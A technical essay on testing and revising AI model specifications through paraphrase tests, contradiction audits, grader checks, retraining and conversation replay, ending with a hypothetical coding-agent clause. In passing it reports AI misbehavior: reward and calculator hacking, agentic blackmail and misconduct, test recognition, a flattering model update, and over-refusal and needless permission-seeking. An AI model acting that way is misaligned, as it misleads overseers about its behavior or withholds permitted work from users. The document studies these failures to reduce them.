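| No sentence | Whether the sentence has any effect |
| A paraphrase that reviewers consider equivalent | Whether the effect depends on the wording |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | Whether any fixed text would have the same effect |
| A different paraphrase in each example | Whether the effect depends on repetition |

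The paraphrase should be the kind of edit that people make without discussion, such as replacing "behave" with "respond". Before training, the tester can sample answers from the starting model under each wording. A large difference in the answers is a warning that the wordings may not be interchangeable, but a small difference doesn't show that they are, since some sentences worked in training without changing the starting model's answers.

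Each trained model then needs testing with the sentence, without it, with a paraphrase and with its opposite. Training on five versions of the instructions with eight seeds each would take 40 runs, while the extra test prompts require only more sampling. The tester should measure the permitted behavior (hacking) separately from broader misconduct. A sentence can prevent the misconduct while the model keeps hacking, or it can suppress both, along with a skill the developer wanted to teach.

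## Revising the specification and testing each new version

A retraining comparison can put an edit in any of the four cells of the first section's table, and each calls for a different response:

| Result | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, behavior stays | Keep the paraphrase and test it again at later revisions |
| Meaning preserved, behavior moves | Look for an ambiguous clause |
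| Meaning changed, behavior stays | Find out where the change got lost |
| Meaning changed, behavior moves as stated | Check for side effects, then adopt the edit |

With few seeds, many results will be too uncertain to fit any of these. The developer can do more runs or list the clause as untested, but shouldn't treat it as having passed.

### When a paraphrase changes behavior

Before rewriting anything, the developer should repeat the comparison with new seeds and ask a few people whether the paraphrase kept the meaning. If careful readers disagree, the clause probably allows two readings, and each wording favors one of them.

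Language models can do much of this reading. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had models write requests that set two of these values against each other, and collected twelve models' answers to more than 300,000 of these requests. A grader scored each answer on each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favor), and the standard deviation of the scores measured how much the models disagreed.

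They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using a majority vote of three judge models. All five models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all break the Model Spec, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For example, when a user asks for risky information that has a plausible research use, the principle "assume best intentions" favors answering, while the safety rules favor refusing.

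The judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and their disagreements also pointed to unclear clauses. In one case, a user wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the model's answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. OpenAI has to decide whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy in the Model Spec.

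Disagreement between models only hints at a problem in the specification, since it can also come from pretraining or other parts of training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Models can also agree with each other while departing from the specification. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement would have missed this conflict.

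In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in the text of the Model Spec itself. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 search each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, show that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

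It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a user pastes in code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask to change, and another requires code that runs.

The requirement to justify each conflict made a large difference. Without it, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real. When the model received the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16 conflicts, none of them real. Nobody knows how many contradictions the full method missed, but the audit cost only $56, so a developer can afford to repeat it at every revision.

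### Narrowing the readings of a clause

Courts have long had to apply ambiguous rules, and they have developed conventions for reading them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned twelve of these conventions into prompts. One tells the judge model to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. If a share p of the twelve readings finds that an answer complies, the disagreement is

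D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split six to six. A split of eleven to one gives about 0.41.

The researchers had a small model propose rewrites of five rules and kept those that reduced disagreement. They measured the results on 5,000 real conversations that they had not used for the rewriting. Two of the rules show what changed:

| Original | Revision | Average disagreement |
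|---|---|---|
| "must minimize overall threats to humanity" | "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty | "must not promote or condone torture" and other cruelty | 0.265 → 0.027 |

The second revision is less demanding than the original. A literal reader could fail a pancake recipe under the original wording because the recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly passes the revision. A rewrite can therefore increase agreement by making a rule easier to satisfy. He et al. had seven people check the revisions for changes of meaning, and in one version of their method they also penalized large edits. They warn that a consistent reading may still differ from the one the writer intended.

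A developer can also leave the clause alone and tell the grader how to read it. In another experiment, He and colleagues gave five judge models 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. On the five rules with the most disagreement, giving every judge the same reading convention usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the conventions did. An instruction like this can affect every clause the grader reads, so the developer should test it like any other edit to the specification.

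### When a real change has no effect

If an edit changes the specification's meaning but the model's behavior stays the same, some step between the text and the trained weights failed to pass on the change. Three checks, ordered from least to most work, cover the steps where this is likely to happen.

To check that the grader interprets a new clause correctly, the model's developer writes a few answers that comply with it and a few that don't, has people label them, and runs the grader on them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own test suite. When the grader and the human label disagree, a reviewer decides whether the rubric was wrong, the grader misread it, or the person made a mistake. In one test, a developer instructs the model to reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The rubric states that only a single haiku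 complies, because short notes like this made the grader more accurate, even though the grader is also given the whole Model Spec.

A grader may not match the model it grades, even when both come from the same company. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed et al. (2026) tested 16 models against their developers' specifications, using each developer's own model as the judge, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%.

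The effect of an edit depends on how many training cases require different behavior under the old and new clauses. If one prompt in 5,000 does, a run with 50,000 prompts contains about ten such cases, which may be too few to teach the model anything. Anthropic's training of Claude 4 had a similar gap. Nearly all of the harmlessness training was chat without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when acting as agents. Adding tool definitions to the same training prompts substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

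Other training data may have overridden the edit. Even a small share of old examples that follow the previous wording can do this, as in Baines and colleagues' experiments, so the developer should search for them, remove them and retrain. Another clause may also still require the old behavior, which an audit like Xie and colleagues' could reveal.

### Comparing repairs

| Repair | Main cost | How it can fail |
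|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | Writers' time and some grader calls | The meaning shifts, or the grader can't follow the longer text |
| Demonstrations for every clause | A few cents per example, plus review and training | The model learns the behavior without its limits |
| Separate criteria | More grader calls for every answer | Nothing covers the quality of the answer as a whole |
| Several independent graders | Several times the grading cost | The graders share the same error |
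| A stronger KL penalty | Almost nothing | Intended changes shrink along with unintended ones |

Clarifying the wording usually comes first because it takes little effort and the other repairs depend on it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) presents detailed definitions for content moderation, including one of harassment that is more than 300 lines long. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 of every 1,000 when they used the long one.

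The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano also improved but still disagreed with Opus in 5.9 of every 1,000. Most of its remaining errors came from reacting to harmful keywords and ignoring the exceptions that followed them. Developers should therefore test new wording on the grader they will use in training. Berlin and Swanda also warn that even the best models may stop following a definition faithfully as its list of exceptions grows.

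Demonstrations of compliant behavior have become cheap to produce. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' *SpecAlign* (2026), one model tries to get another to break a rule. When it succeeds, the model being trained writes a compliant answer to the same request with the rules in view, and the violating and compliant answers become a training pair. Each pair cost about four cents. Training on 277 to 720 pairs for each set of 8 to 13 rules raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 in one model, 0.89 to 0.93 in another and 0.83 to 0.92 in a third.

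At that price, 50 pairs for each of the Model Spec's 405 rules would cost about $770, not counting training and human review. However, any contradiction in the rules ends up in the examples. The examples also need to include cases just outside each rule, or the model may apply the rule everywhere, as Google DeepMind's model did when it asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

Splitting two-part criteria, the edit suggested for Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, doesn't help with qualities that no criterion covers.

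Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each err 10% of the time independently, their majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. For this reason, Berlin and Swanda recommend using models from different companies. They also treat disagreement among graders as a reason to fix the definition instead of taking a vote.

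A stronger KL penalty makes the model less sensitive to every reward edit, including corrections. For example, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 means that a 0.3 change in reward multiplies an answer's odds by 4.5 instead of 20. This reduces the effect of a mistaken edit, but also of the edit that corrects it. The penalty in reinforcement learning does not change what the model learned earlier from documents and demonstrations.

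### Tests to rerun at every revision

Berlin and Swanda rerun the same test set after each change to a definition, as software developers do, to catch anything the change broke. When models disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a patch, which a person reviews before the tests run again. A series of narrow patches raised the F1 score of their harassment definition from 0.47 to 0.65. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

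For a specification that feeds training, a similar suite could look like this:

| When | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit | Audit the text for contradictions | The new wording conflicts with another clause |
| Every edit | Grade a fixed set of answers under paraphrases and deletions | A paraphrase changes verdicts, or a deletion doesn't |
| Every batch of edits | Retrain a small model with several seeds | Behavior moves under a paraphrase, or stays the same after a deletion |
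| Every release | Train at full size and replay real conversations | Behavior changes in an unplanned way by more than a limit set beforehand |

Deletions belong in the suite only where no other clause requires the same conduct.

Retraining for every edit costs too much, so this schedule tests edits in batches. If a batch of eight edits causes a problem, the developer can retrain with half of them, then keep halving the group that could contain the cause, and identify a single responsible edit in three rounds. This method fails if the problem comes from a combination of edits, as OpenAI believed had happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. Changes to rewards and to widely consulted passages therefore deserve separate tests.

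Guo and Wolfe's suite has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, or fewer than three per clause. Xie and colleagues found that 126 principles, nearly a third of their total, lack the labels that OpenAI appears to use to organize its tests. A developer who edits a clause needs to write perhaps a few hundred new prompts for it. Guo and Wolfe expect to update their prompts as the Model Spec changes, which is reasonable, but the prompts for unedited clauses should stay fixed so that scores remain comparable.

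A more serious objection is that tuning a specification to pass these tests could make the model's behavior insensitive to corrections the specification needs. A model that ignores a clause passes every paraphrase test, so a clause should pass only if changes to its meaning also change behavior. If a paraphrase moves behavior by 1 point and a reversal moves it by 2, the clause has almost no effect. A clause with a paraphrase effect of 4 points and a reversal effect of 60 is much better, although it scores worse on the paraphrase test.

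Tuning to a test can also improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on that test was near zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. A developer can guard against this by hiding some of the paraphrases and prompts from the people who write the specification, and by replacing any hidden item that has influenced a revision.

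Outsiders currently see little of this work. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that developers should describe how they get models to follow their specifications and report how well the models do. Publishing results for each edited clause with the list of changes would be a useful way to report this.

### Replaying real conversations

Before a new model is released, OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a change will matter to users, which tests written for particular clauses can't show. The simulation takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often each kind of misbehavior occurs.

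OpenAI made forecasts of this kind for 20 types of misbehavior and compared them with the rates it measured after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 6.7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. In 13 cases that Williams and colleagues examined, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and tests built from difficult prompts did so in 7.

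The simulation did less well when little changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was more accurate than the simulation for nine of the 20 types. This matters for specification edits because most of them should leave most behavior unchanged.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognize them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. An edit that only makes a model more likely to suspect it is being tested is therefore less likely to look like an improvement.

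To test a revision, the developer can replay the same conversations with one model trained on the old specification and one trained on the new. Many of OpenAI's largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences affect both models, so the resulting errors should partly cancel in a comparison.

Rare behavior still takes a lot of data to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, a developer needs about 235,000 answers from each model. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If a clause seldom applies, the developer should first select the conversations where it does.

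Researchers without access to private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. They were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replay also partly addresses the objection that a list of edit operators covers only known faults, because an automated audit can search the new answers for any kind of misbehavior without knowing which edit might have caused it. The evidence that this works is limited to calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Replay would also miss misbehavior that occurs only in new kinds of conversation.

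### One clause from first result to decision

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company's constitution for a coding agent includes the clause "Check with the user before making significant changes". An editor proposes replacing it with "Confirm major changes with the user first", which everyone considers equivalent. The developer trains a small model eight times on each version, and the standard deviation between runs is 5 points on every measure.

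The models ask before deleting a user's file 62% of the time with the original clause and 48% of the time with the paraphrase. This difference of 14 percentage points is too large to be chance, so the developer looks for an ambiguity.

Four models from different companies then judge 200 recorded attempts against the original clause, and they disagree on 70. In 55 of those, the agent had deleted a temporary file that it had created itself. The judges can't settle whether this is a "significant" change, so the developer asks the people responsible for the constitution. They decide that the agent should ask only about files it didn't create, and write a new clause:

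"Ask before deleting or overwriting any file you did not create during this task. Delete your own temporary files without asking."

The judges now disagree on 12 attempts instead of 70. The developer makes 300 pairs of examples for about $12. In half of them the right answer is to ask, and in the other half it is to go ahead. The small model then goes through eight training runs on each of three further versions:

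| Version | Asks about a user's file | Asks about its own temporary file |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 62% | 41% |
| Paraphrase of the original | 48% | 30% |
| New clause | 91% | 12% |
| Paraphrase of the new clause | 90% | 13% |
| New clause and its examples deleted | 57% | 36% |

Behavior moved in both intended directions, and deleting the new clause and its examples undid the change. In the first column, the 90% interval for the difference between the new clause and its paraphrase runs from about −3.4 to 5.4 points. That is within the 6-point margin the developer had set beforehand, so the paraphrase passes there, and it also passes in the second column.

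These results come from a small model and may not carry over to a large one, so the developer uses them only to choose which version to train at full size. The full-size model asks about users' files 88% of the time and about its own 10% of the time, so the results did carry over. But when the developer replays conversations, it finds a side effect that the small models' tests didn't cover. When users ask for ordinary edits to a paragraph, the model now asks for permission first 6% of the time, up from 2%.

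Earlier full-size runs suggest a standard deviation of 0.5 points for this measure, so a difference between two runs must exceed about 1.4 points to be significant. The rise also exceeds the 2-point limit the developer had set for unplanned changes. The developer holds back the release, adds 100 examples in which the model edits text without asking, and trains again. The share falls to 2.4%, while the rates for files stay within a point of those in the previous run.

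The developer adopts the new clause and adds its paraphrase, the version with the clause deleted, and the paragraph-editing requests to the test suite. The revision took 40 small training runs and two large ones. That many runs would be excessive for most sentences in a constitution, but may be justified for one that determines whether an agent deletes people's files.
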